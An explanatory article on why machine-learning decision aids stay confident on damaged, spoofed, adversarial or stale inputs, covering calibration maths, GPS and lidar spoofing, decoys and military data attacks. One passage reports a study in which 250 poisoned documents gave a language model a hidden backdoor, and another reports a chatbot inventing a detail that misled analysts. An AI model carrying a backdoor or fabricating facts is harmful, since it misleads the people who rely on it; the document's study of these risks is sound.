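# Why machine-learning decision aids give confident wrong answers when their inputs are damaged, spoofed or misleading

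## What a decision aid's confidence score measures

A decision aid is software that turns data into a recommendation, which a person or another system acts on. The recommendation may be a label for an object in a satellite picture, a likely diagnosis or a summary of intelligence reports. Aids built on machine learning usually attach a confidence score between 0 and 1. Users need that score most when the data are bad, for example because a sensor has failed, somebody has forged a signal or a document is out of date. The score should drop in such cases, but it often stays high and the aid returns a plausible wrong answer.

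A much-repeated example is a US Air Force test of an experimental target-recognition program, which Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described in December 2021. The program first processed images from a sensor that searched for one surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. The testers then switched it to a sensor that searched for several missiles from almost straight above. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Simpson put the program's accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent" and its confidence at 90 percent. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

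This is an official's remark, not a published test. Simpson did not give the number of images, the accuracy for the original sensor, or the method used to measure confidence. The 90% could be an average score per detection or an estimate of the overall hit rate. Later versions add no evidence. Air Force Magazine repeated the Defense One story in a digest that same month, and Air Force Times reported in 2026 that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", which goes further than Simpson's claim.

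Poor accuracy on an unfamiliar view is not very surprising. According to Pentagon figures cited in the same Air Force Times article, Maven, a US military targeting platform, correctly identifies about 60% of objects overall (human analysts manage 84%) and fewer than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. It is odder that the confidence in Simpson's story did not fall with the accuracy. Whether that counts as a malfunction depends on what the score measures.

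### From an input to one number

Take an image classifier with three classes: missile launcher, lorry and building. The image enters as a grid of numbers. Layers of arithmetic, with weights that training has fixed, turn the grid into a list of features and then into three raw class scores, the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to 1:

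$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the logits are 4.0 for launcher, 1.5 for lorry and 0.5 for building. Their exponentials are 54.6, 4.5 and 1.6. Dividing each by their sum, 60.7, gives softmax values of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The aid recommends "launcher", which has the largest value, and reports 0.90 as its confidence.

The softmax output depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from all three still gives 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. If low logits for all three classes meant that the picture did not look much like anything in the training set, softmax would discard that information. The three values also have to sum to 1 whatever the picture shows, so unless the designers add a "none of these" class, a photograph of a cow gets a distribution over launcher, lorry and building.

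The score depends heavily on the size of the gaps between the logits. Doubling the three logits raises the score from 0.90 to 0.99 and halving them lowers it to 0.68, without changing the recommendation. The formula doesn't keep the gaps small on strange inputs. In one common family of networks, confidence provably approaches 1 as inputs move far from the training data in almost any direction.

Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the average cross-entropy loss over the labelled examples. The loss for each example is minus the natural logarithm of the softmax value on the correct class, so a value of 0.90 gives a loss of 0.11 and a value of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

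This loss is the reason for reading a softmax value as a probability. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) notes that the expected loss is lowest exactly when the model's outputs equal the true class probabilities for each input. But that expectation is taken over the distribution the training data came from, and a real training set is finite. Once a network classifies almost all of its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by pushing the network's scores closer to 1. Guo and colleagues linked this effect to the overconfidence of large networks of that time, though they did not claim that one caused the other. The loss is computed only on pictures in the training set, so it puts no direct pressure on the scores that other pictures get.

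### Calibration belongs to a model and a population

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of all the answers that a model gives at 90% confidence, 90% are right. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ the model's answer, $Y$ the truth and $\hat{P}$ the confidence score, perfect calibration means

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

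The common yardstick is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the $n$ answers into bins by confidence. In each bin $B_m$ take the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, ignore its sign, and average these gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

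In an invented case with 20 answers, a model gives the same spread of confidence scores on the data its developers tested it on and on new data from the field.

| Confidence | Answers | Mean score | Right on test data | Gap | Right on new data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 5 | 0.50 | 2 (40%) | 0.10 | 1 (20%) | 0.30 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 5 | 0.70 | 3 (60%) | 0.10 | 1 (20%) | 0.50 |
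| 0.8 to 1.0 | 10 | 0.95 | 9 (90%) | 0.05 | 3 (30%) | 0.65 |

On the test data the ECE is ¼ × 0.10 + ¼ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.075. This is within the range of 0.04 to 0.10 that Guo and colleagues found for most of the networks they examined, before any correction. On the new data the same sum gives 0.525. The model and its scores are unchanged, but the share of right answers fell from 70% to 25% because the inputs changed.

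A model should be called calibrated only on particular data, because the probability in the definition is taken over a joint distribution of inputs and true labels, and a different distribution gives a different probability. Scores can therefore become miscalibrated even when nothing is wrong with any single input. Suppose an aid reads chest X-rays in a specialist clinic where half the patients have a disease, and its score of 0.80 for "disease" is right 80% of the time. A hospital then uses it to screen the general public, of whom 5% have the disease. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a correction for this change in base rate, which shifts the log-odds of every prediction. In plain odds, 0.80 is 4 to 1. The base rate has gone from 1 to 1 down to 1 to 19, so the corrected odds are 4 to 19, or 17%, but the aid still outputs 0.80. The correction works only if somebody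 knows the new base rate and sick patients look the same in both places.

There is no such formula for damaged images, but the effect has been measured. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a list of features) on four satellite-image datasets, with the same simple kind of classifier on top of each. On clean images, mean accuracy was about 0.84 and expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.03 and 0.04. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, mean accuracy fell to 0.15, while ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 depending on the encoder. Almost all of the calibration error was overconfidence. Simulated sensor noise did more harm than cloud, and motion blur did much less. There may be little left to recognise when cloud covers the whole scene, so the low accuracy is unsurprising, but a calibrated score would also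 have fallen to about 0.15.

Good calibration on clean images did not even predict which encoders would be better calibrated under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues ranked all 16 by ECE on clean images and again by ECE under medium cloud. The rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Their clouds are synthetic and only roughly approximate real ones. Still, a buyer who compares two aids on clean test data learns almost nothing about which will give better calibrated scores in bad weather.

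Engineers can reduce miscalibration with a simple method called temperature scaling, but it has the same limit. The method, which Guo and colleagues recommended, divides all logits by a single number $T$ before the softmax step, which never changes the recommendation. With $T = 2$, the confidence in the launcher example falls from 0.90 to 0.68. The engineer picks the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on a set of held-out examples. On one large network, Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. They also stated that the method assumes training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. According to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), most of the field long tested its methods only under that assumption.

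The benefit fades when inputs no longer resemble the data used to fit the temperature $T$. Lehmann and colleagues fitted $T$ on 400 clean images per dataset and found that it could not counteract the damage from the corruptions. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that such corrections helped recent vision models on familiar data and mild corruption, but could be worse than no correction under severe shift. This can happen when a model is underconfident on clean data. The best $T$ is then below 1, which raises the model's confidence on every input, including those where it is mostly wrong.

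Even on the right population, a low ECE doesn't show that the confidence score for a particular X-ray is reliable, because calibration is an average over many cases. A weather service that forecasts the long-run average chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are useless for telling wet days from dry ones. Similarly, a bin with 90% accuracy may contain a large group of easy cases, all correct, and a small group of cases from a faulty scanner, all wrong.

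### Ambiguity and ignorance in the same score

A person may be at fifty-fifty about both a coin toss and a vocabulary question, such as whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*). A dictionary can resolve only the vocabulary question. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, which means the case itself is ambiguous. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of knowledge. In a trained model, epistemic uncertainty usually comes from training data that were limited, biased or incomplete (Manchingal, 2025, *Epistemic Deep Learning*).

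A softmax score can be the same whether the uncertainty comes from an ambiguous picture or from a lack of similar training pictures. Suppose five networks learn the same task from the same data, with different random starting weights. Picture A shows a vehicle under netting. Similar pictures appeared thousands of times in training, and 60% of them showed a launcher, so all five networks give "launcher" a score of about 0.60. Picture B shows a vehicle from an angle that never appeared in training, and the networks give "launcher" scores of 0.98, 0.15, 0.90, 0.07 and 0.90, which also average 0.60. The score for A is a sound estimate that more training pictures would not change, whereas the average for B is the chance result of five arbitrary extrapolations.

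An aid with one network shows even less than that. On picture B it might report 0.98 for "launcher", or 0.93 for "something else", and there is no second number to reveal that a different random start would have produced the opposite. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) states this formally: a learner that commits to one hypothesis and outputs one distribution per input can express aleatoric uncertainty only. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collected a list of papers and talks to the same effect and called the view a general belief. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give two photographs that a well-known image network mislabelled as "typewriter keyboard" at 83% and "stone wall" at 88%. Nothing in those two percentages separates them from correct answers at the same level. (Comparing several networks is an obvious remedy, but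 no sure one. Lehmann and colleagues averaged five classifiers on top of each encoder, and the overconfidence under corruption remained.)

The source of an aid's doubt matters when someone can refuse to decide, wait or collect more information, which is the normal situation of an analyst with a second sensor or a doctor who can order another scan. If the aid has to answer, a score of 0.60 leads to the same best choice wherever the doubt came from. Hüllermeier and Waegeman attribute this argument to Bayesian statisticians and accept it for forced decisions. They also concede that the line between irreducible ambiguity and ignorance can move. Two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly once a second is available, so what looked like irreducible ambiguity was ignorance. For example, a launcher and a lorry may be indistinguishable from above but easy to tell apart from the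 side.

Simpson's program fits the second kind, as far as we can tell from the remark. If its training data held only oblique views, its uncertainty about overhead views should have been epistemic, which an ordinary softmax output does not represent separately.

### Three meanings of confidence in a language model

With language models the word "confidence" covers three quantities, and they can point in different directions.

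Token probability is the measure most similar to the classifier's score. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step a softmax over its whole vocabulary gives the probability of each possible next token. To score a finished answer, researchers often take the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so an answer of two tokens at 0.9 and 0.8 gets about 0.85. This score measures how expected the wording was in its context. It may also track whether the answer is true, and it often does so fairly well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter.

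The score depends heavily on context, though. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each answer fixed and varied only the text before it, using five open models and four question sets. The mean token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Context also affected how often the score ranked a right answer above a wrong one, which was 57% of the time in the bare context and 76% in the original. So a model's "internal confidence" in an answer is not a single quantity.

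Stated confidence is what the model writes when a user asks how sure it is, such as "90%". This number is generated text, and no rule ties it to the token probabilities. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which models rated their own explanations at 94% on average, however good or bad the explanations were. When Kim and Kang supplied answers for the models to rate, the stated figures differed little between correct answers and plausible wrong ones. In their main comparison, the measure that looked better calibrated, stated confidence or token probability, changed in 8 of 20 settings depending on where they read the token score. A vendor's claim that one of these scores is well calibrated therefore means little without the exact prompt. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that many closed models do not expose token probabilities,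 so the stated figure may be the only number available.

Most users don't ask for a confidence score and instead judge by the answer's tone. Hedges such as "possibly" or "almost certainly" have rough numerical meanings for human readers, and *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a meta-analysis of 35 such expressions to match them to probabilities. Readers take a fluent paragraph without hedges as nearly certain. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a model's explanation, but not its token-based score, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy, and they trusted longer explanations more even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. They lacked information about the model's confidence, which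 is a different problem from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Rewording the explanations to match the token-based score narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy. The models tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are now old.

That repair helps only to the extent that the underlying score is reliable. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared how decisive reasoning models' wording is with three estimates of their internal confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters got 6% right. Its wording averaged 0.68 for decisiveness on a 0-to-1 scale, and the three internal estimates averaged 0.65, 0.71 and 0.73. These figures describe the reasoning steps and not the final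 answer alone, and the model is small by current standards. But on average the tone was already close to the internal scores, and all four averages were about ten times the accuracy.

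## Damaged, spoofed and misleading inputs: how they differ

When a decision aid gives a wrong answer with high confidence, either its model made an error on good data or it processed bad data correctly. Engineers can address the first problem by improving the model, but that won't help with the second, so it helps to identify which problem an aid has before trying to fix it.

Suppose a decision aid examines reports and satellite pictures to assess whether a missile launcher is in a certain yard. Its inputs can cause errors in five ways.

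Corruption is unintentional damage to an input, such as cloud, noise, motion blur or a failed row of pixels. The launcher is in the yard, but the picture of it is poor.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model misread it. The attacker uses optimisation, often guided by the model's own gradients, to find an effective change, such as one that switches the model's label for a picture from "launcher" to "lorry". A person looking at the altered picture usually still sees a launcher.

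Spoofing means feeding a sensor or data channel a forged signal that the system accepts as genuine. Someone might slip a synthetic picture of a launcher into the channel that normally carries the satellite's images. The aid correctly labels the picture "launcher", but the satellite never took it. *Military Deception*, a 2019 War on the Rocks article, likewise distinguishes adversarial examples, which machine-learning systems misidentify, from deepfakes, which are synthetic images that look real.

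Planted false content is a false statement that someone puts in text or records for the aid to read, such as an invented eyewitness report or a doctored cargo manifest. The channel delivers exactly what the author wrote.

Stale data were accurate when recorded but no longer are. An old picture may show a launcher that left last week, or a naval facility that has since become a school. Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine* describes an example of the second case, the US strike on Minab in Iran.

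Training-data poisoning differs from these five, although writers on military AI often discuss them together. INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, defines data poisoning as the manipulation of training data, pre-trained models or the upstream repositories they come from. This changes the model, not the input, so a poisoned aid can misread a good picture. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports a joint study by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 tampered documents were enough to give a language model a backdoor (a hidden response to a trigger chosen by the attacker). The number needed did not grow with the size of the model.

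The same false web page can do either kind of harm. If the aid retrieves the page while answering a question, it is planted content, and deleting it solves the problem. If the aid was trained on the page, deleting it doesn't undo the harm, because training has already changed the model's weights.

### Intent and the perfect reader

The five conditions differ in whether someone intended the error and whether a perfect reader of the same data would also be fooled. A perfect reader here means one who extracts everything the data contain and knows what genuine data of that kind look like, but has no other source of information.

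| Condition | Did someone intend the error? | Would a perfect reader be fooled? |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | No | No. If the damage is too heavy, the reader says so |
| Adversarial example | Yes | No. The picture still shows a launcher |
| Spoofing | Yes | Yes, if the forgery is good enough |
| Planted false content | Yes | Yes, unless something else in the data contradicts it |
| Stale data | No | Yes, unless the data carry a date that gives them away |

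The repairs that can work depend on whether the input data contain enough information for a better answer. With corrupted inputs and adversarial examples they do, so better training, or a confidence score that drops when the picture is poor, could in principle fix the problem. With a good forgery, a well-planted lie or an undated old photograph, even a flawless model would return the same wrong answer. Only information from outside those data helps, such as a second sensor reading, a date, a report from someone who goes and looks, or signal authentication, which checks where a transmission came from.

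Intent matters because it affects how well test results predict later failures. An airport can estimate how often it has fog and test its cameras accordingly. An attacker strikes when an error will do the most harm and changes methods once the defender has fixed the last one, so a failure rate measured last year may be a poor guide to today's.

Intent can be hard to establish, though. GPS re-radiators repeat satellite signals, for example inside a hangar where a receiver would otherwise get none. Slides from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2016) list a case from May 2010 in which spoofing from such equipment set off false ground-proximity warnings in aircraft. The spoofing was unintentional. Most aircraft that receive forged signals today are also not the intended targets, which are usually drones and missiles. The uncertainty may be worse with complex military systems. The Atlantic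 Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* warns that users will find it difficult to distinguish foreign interference from a system failure.

The answer to the second question can also change, because it depends on which data the reader gets. Satellite navigation shows this well.

### Forged satellite signals in aircraft and ships

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the timing of radio signals that travel more than 20,000 km from satellites and arrive so weak that a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026) distinguishes jamming, which disrupts or blocks the signals, from spoofing, which transmits false ones and can lead aircraft systems to calculate an incorrect position.

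Jamming usually triggers warnings because the receiver can tell that it has lost its signal, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ explains. Spoofing gives the receiver what looks like a normal signal, so it keeps showing a position, but the wrong one.

GPS spoofing and jamming have both become common. The airlines' association IATA (2026) found that reported spoofing incidents in 2025 were 193% above their 2023 level, and reported jamming was up 67%. Some of the rise may come from crews reporting more. *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (The Hitavada, 2025) gives another IATA series, with an estimated 59 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022, but this series counts lost signals rather than forged ones. A researcher who tracks the problem told CNN that interference of either kind affects around 900 flights a day (Hunt, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*,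 2026).

The best-known effect is a false terrain warning. Airliners carry a system that warns the crew when they are about to fly into the ground. Its forward-looking part takes the aircraft's position from GPS, looks up the surrounding terrain in a stored map and compares it with the aircraft's height and path. If high ground lies ahead, the system gives a spoken warning to pull up. If it receives a false position near a mountain while the aircraft is cruising safely over flat country, it gives the same warning, even though it has done the lookup and comparison correctly.

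*GNSS RFI issues challenges and mitigations in Thai Airways*, a presentation on the website of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, gives the airline's figures for 2024 and 2025. Thai Airways counted spoofing on 499 of 2,793 flights, or 17.87%. Of 795 recorded effects of lost or false GPS signals, 255 were "terrain, pull up" warnings. The airspace around Yangon accounted for 68% of the cases, so the rate depends heavily on where an airline flies and is not an average for air travel.

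The FAA warns in slides that an aircraft may be unable to identify or deselect an erroneous GPS signal, and that pilots cannot mute or turn down the spoken warnings. A pilot told Hunt that some pilots switch off the terrain function instead, and ICAO (2026) lists this among the effects of interference, along with false alerts. The aircraft then has no forward-looking warning if it does approach a mountain.

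The effects of spoofing can also outlast the forged signal. A 2024 workgroup on GPS spoofing, whose findings ICAO published, called the degraded ground-proximity warning its greatest safety concern because the system does not work correctly after spoofing, even when GPS comes back. The FAA's 2026 interference guide, as quoted in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide*, also says that effects can persist and that the false position or time can be "hazardously misleading".

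People disagree about how dangerous this is. The president of the international pilots' federation told Hunt that passengers need not worry and that spoofing is an operational nuisance, though he also feared that pilots would stop trusting their warnings. The most serious case so far is the crash of an Azerbaijan Airlines flight in Kazakhstan in December 2024, which killed at least 38 of the 67 people on board. The pilots had lost GPS and received "pull up" warnings near Grozny, where they tried twice to land in fog. Vladimir Putin later said that Russian air-defence missiles, fired at a drone, had exploded near the aircraft. Two navigation specialists told Hunt that interference had prevented the landing but was not the primary cause of the crash.

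A pilot with a full set of instruments can often detect a forged GPS signal that would fool the warning system. The forged signal often makes the aircraft's position or clock jump, and the new position disagrees with the inertial navigation, which works out movement from the aircraft's own accelerations. Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation told Hunt that better software filters could catch such jumps. Even a perfect reader of the GPS position would be fooled if it had no other input. The aircraft already carries instruments that would often reveal the forgery, but the warning system doesn't use them. A forger who shifts the position slowly would leave fewer clues.

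A false position also spreads to other people's systems. Of the effects that Thai Airways recorded, 475 concerned the radio broadcasts that aircraft use to report their position to controllers and other traffic. Ships broadcast their identity, course and GPS position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). When somebody spoofs a ship's GPS receiver, the crew unknowingly broadcasts a false position to everyone in range, including companies that resell tracking data. A crew that wants to hide can also falsify its own broadcast, and an outsider can transmit messages for a ship that does not exist, since ordinary AIS messages carry no proof of who sent them. A decision aid that monitors suspicious shipping then plots the vessel at the false position.

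### Laser spoofing of vehicle lidar

Many self-driving cars find obstacles with lidar, which sends out laser pulses and times their return. Software then searches the resulting three-dimensional cloud of points for cars and people. An attacker with a laser can add points for an object that isn't there or erase the points of a real one.

Until recently, researchers had demonstrated LiDAR spoofing only in laboratories or against very slow vehicles. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), tested it on a private test road against a car driving at up to 60 km/h. They used a roadside device to try to hide a pedestrian from the approaching car. At 60 km/h, the detection software missed the pedestrian in at least 96% of cases as the car closed from 70 m to 20 m away. Twenty metres is the braking distance at that speed,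 excluding reaction time.

Without the attack, the same software found the pedestrian 76% to 100% of the time over that stretch, so the attack caused nearly all of those misses. A second attack, aimed at a lidar that checks whether returning pulses are its own, hid the pedestrian every time at 60 km/h at distances beyond 40 m. Its results at closer range are hard to interpret because the detector found the pedestrian only about half the time even without an attack.

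Both of these detectors are neural networks. Sato and colleagues also tested a complete vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, with an object finder that involves no learning and treats each cluster of nearby laser points as an obstacle. In normal operation the vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable mock car, but under attack it drove into the mock car. In another test the team projected a ghost wall across the road, and the vehicle stopped and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

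Site limits kept the vehicle to at most 5 km/h in the crash test and 15 km/h in the ghost-wall test, so nobody has shown a fast self-driving car crashing in this way. The 60 km/h results concern only what the software detected. Sato and colleagues add that commercial operators such as Waymo may have their own countermeasures. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PhantomLiDAR*, manipulated lidar output with electromagnetic interference instead of lasers.

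A perfect reader could detect an attack that hides an object more easily than one that invents an object. The hiding attack works much like jamming. It leaves an unusual random scatter of points, which Sato and colleagues think should not be hard to detect, so a perfect reader would notice that the lidar was blind in that direction. The object detectors in these tests did not detect this. They list only the objects they find, so a blinded sector gives the same result as an empty road, whereas a jammed GPS receiver reports that it has no position. The ghost wall is harder to detect because its points do form a wall. A camera would show that nothing was there, but Sato and colleagues consider today's combinations of sensors far from a sufficient defence, partly because highly automated vehicles rely so heavily on lidar.

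Rule-based systems fail on false input just as the learned detectors do, so these failures can't all be blamed on neural networks and their inflated confidence. The terrain warning applies a hand-written rule to a stored map, and Autoware uses geometry to group points. The lidar tests don't establish which kind of system is easier to fool, because the learned and rule-based systems ran with different sensors, speeds and targets. But the tests do show that replacing a network with explicit rules would not remove the problem.

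### Decoys and the base rate

A decoy is a fake object placed in the scene, rather than a forgery in the data channel, so a working sensor takes a genuine picture of it. Under the two questions, decoys belong with spoofing, because someone intends the error and a good enough decoy fools a perfect reader.

Decoys are common in the war in Ukraine. An October 2026 article in War on the Rocks describes two Russian types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, which fly alongside armed drones. Each carries a lens that makes its radar signature similar to an armed Shahed's. According to media reports, decoys make up half the drones in some swarms. They cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. If half the drones in a swarm were unarmed and their radar signatures matched an armed Shahed's exactly, any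 single radar contact would have a 50% chance of being armed, however good the radar.

What this does to a confidence score is easiest to see in an invented case. An aid picks out 100 launcher-like objects in satellite pictures and gives each a confidence of 95%. Ground checks find that 95 are launchers, so the score is exactly right. The enemy then sets out 95 perfect decoys, one for each launcher. The aid now picks out 195 objects, still at 95% each, but the true share of launchers is

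$$\frac{95}{195} \approx 49\%.$$

Nothing in the aid has changed, and no picture is damaged. Bayes' rule shows why a better model would not help. For an object with appearance $x$, the odds that it is a launcher and not a decoy are

$$\frac{P(\text{launcher} \mid x)}{P(\text{decoy} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{launcher})}{P(x \mid \text{decoy})} \times \frac{P(\text{launcher})}{P(\text{decoy})}.$$

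The first factor on the right is what the picture contributes. A perfect decoy looks exactly like a launcher, so this factor is 1 and the result depends only on the relative numbers of launchers and decoys, which the picture does not show.

Someone who knew them could correct the score, in the same way as for the chest X-ray aid that a hospital moved to general screening. But an enemy can change the true share deliberately to mislead, which doesn't happen with disease rates. Another 95 decoys put out overnight would bring the true share down to 33%.

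Retraining offers limited help. If inspectors visited all 195 sites and engineers retrained the aid on their findings, it would learn to give every launcher-like object a score of about 49%. That score would reflect the uncertainty and give a commander reason to look again before firing, but the aid still couldn't distinguish the real launchers from the others. The improvement in the score would also come from the inspectors' findings rather than from a better reading of the pictures.

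Real decoys are rarely perfect, and sensors help identify the imperfect ones. If a thermal camera rules out four in five decoys and no real launchers, 19 decoys remain among 119 objects (assuming the original five false alarms also remain), and the share of real launchers rises to 80%. Cost also limits the deceiver. According to the War on the Rocks article, high-end inflatable copies of armoured vehicles cost $10,000 to $100,000 each, so 95 of them would cost roughly $1 million to $10 million. The small attack drones that might hit them now cost about $400. A decoy can still be worth its price if it saves an expensive vehicle or draws the enemy to the wrong place.

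Whether decoys do this to learned classifiers in the field is unknown. The article's author founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, but he is candid about the evidence. At Pokrovsk in January 2025, he saw Russian soldiers react to a fake radio call. He calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He expects a decoy to work only for a while, probably a short one, because a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label a known fake. Outsiders cannot check this because armies do not publish what their classifiers decide.

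### Attacks on data as a military strategy

Several writers expect attacks on data to become a routine weapon against military decision aids. The simplest argument is that as armies come to rely on these aids, an enemy gains more by misleading them. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* adds that taking in more data makes an aid both more useful and more exposed. Few outsiders can tamper with a military's own satellites, but designers get better results by adding commercial and open-source material, which anyone can corrupt by posting a forged photograph or broadcasting a false ship position.

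Forging is also getting easier, since the same technology that analyses images can produce them. The 2019 article in War on the Rocks argued that this favours the side that hides, because that side knows the truth about its own forces and can model them in detail, while the other side has to work from noisy and possibly false data. It also predicted that combining many sensors would help little, because the software that merges their readings relies on approximations and assumptions that a deceiver can exploit.

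Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) urges the United States to covertly poison the training data of its adversaries' systems. A later Lieber Institute essay, *Poisoned Wells Before The War*, argues that the law of armed conflict handles data poisoning fairly well once a war has begun, and that the harder legal problem is the period before. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), commissioned by the British foreign ministry, warns that attacks on military AI could undermine strategic stability as reliance on the technology grows.

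According to the Atlantic Council study, military AI has no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability, only larger consequences, and people are a weaker point than data, algorithms or computing power. An attacker may have little reason to forge a sensor feed if a phishing email will do. Deception also takes effort that an army could spend on fighting, and the 2019 article concedes that deception is worse than useless if the enemy sees through it.

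The public evidence is thin, too. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from a US policy institute, lists deliberate corruption among the ways military decision aids can fail, but its evidence comes from experiments. A Breaking Defense opinion piece (2026) calls poisoned models the harder and neglected part of the problem, but says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered them in its own systems. One example in the Homeland Security Newswire article does not fit its argument well. US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran, but according to Business Today, the chatbot generated the false detail without an enemy having planted anything.

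Forged satellite navigation signals are already in routine use, and they fool systems that use no machine learning. The evidence that forged inputs also threaten machine-learning military aids comes from adversaries' incentives, experiments and attacks that work against other systems. This is enough to justify taking the threat seriously when designing an aid, but not to estimate how often such attacks succeed. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred, because an army whose aid had been fooled might mistake the attack for a malfunction, and if it did recognise the attack, it would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

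## Why confidence stays high on damaged or unfamiliar inputs

A decision aid could give a low confidence score when a picture is too heavily clouded to judge, but it often doesn't. The usual explanation is that training rewards only right answers on the training data, the softmax has no "none of these" option, and logits can keep growing as inputs move away from that data.

### What training and the softmax leave open

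If no training picture shows thick cloud, the training loss is the same whether the network gives a picture of thick cloud a score of 0.34 or 0.99.

Adding other inputs to the training can test this premise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) did this with small image classifiers in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. One classifier sorted photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle. After normal training, its average confidence was 0.95 on ordinary test photographs and 0.83 on smoothed random noise. The team then trained it again with an added loss term that penalised confidence on noise images and their close variants. Confidence on noise fell to 0.10, the lowest possible value with ten classes, and the error rate on ordinary photographs did not rise.

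The penalty lowered confidence on some inputs that it did not target, but not on others. Average confidence on pictures of house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26. On photographs of a hundred other kinds of object, which look much more like the training data, it stayed at 0.76. Engineers can penalise confidence on the strange inputs they think of, but this does not guarantee low confidence on others.

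A softmax network can only choose among the classes it knows. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) points out that deep networks are built for closed-set recognition, in which every input belongs to a known class. Rejecting answers with a low softmax value helped somewhat but did not deal with "fooling images", which look meaningless to people and still get a confident label.

The lack of a "none of these" class explains why an aid labels a photograph of a cow "lorry", but not why it does so with a confidence of 0.95. When the three logits are equal, a softmax over three classes outputs 0.33 for each, and a reader would see from those scores that the aid had no basis for choosing. A score of 0.95 requires one logit to be well above the others, even when the input looks nothing like the training data.

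### How logits grow away from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that the logits do move apart in this way in ReLU networks, a large family of networks. Units in a ReLU network pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative number with zero. The rest of the network multiplies by fixed weights, adds fixed constants, or takes averages and maxima.

As long as a change to the input doesn't switch any unit between passing its number on and outputting zero, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, so it changes along a straight line. When a unit switches, the slope changes. The network is therefore piecewise linear. It divides the space of possible inputs into regions, with one linear formula for the logits in each. The number of regions is finite because the number of units is finite.

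Now take an image $x$ and multiply all its values by a factor $\alpha$ that grows without limit. The input moves outwards along a straight ray. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't re-enter it, and since there are only finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on the logit of class $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha s_k + a_k,$$

where the slope $s_k$ and the constant $a_k$ no longer change. The class with the steepest slope pulls away from all the others. Its softmax value is

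$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{-\alpha (s_k - s_j) - (a_k - a_j)}},$$

and every term in the sum shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows, so $p_k$ approaches 1.

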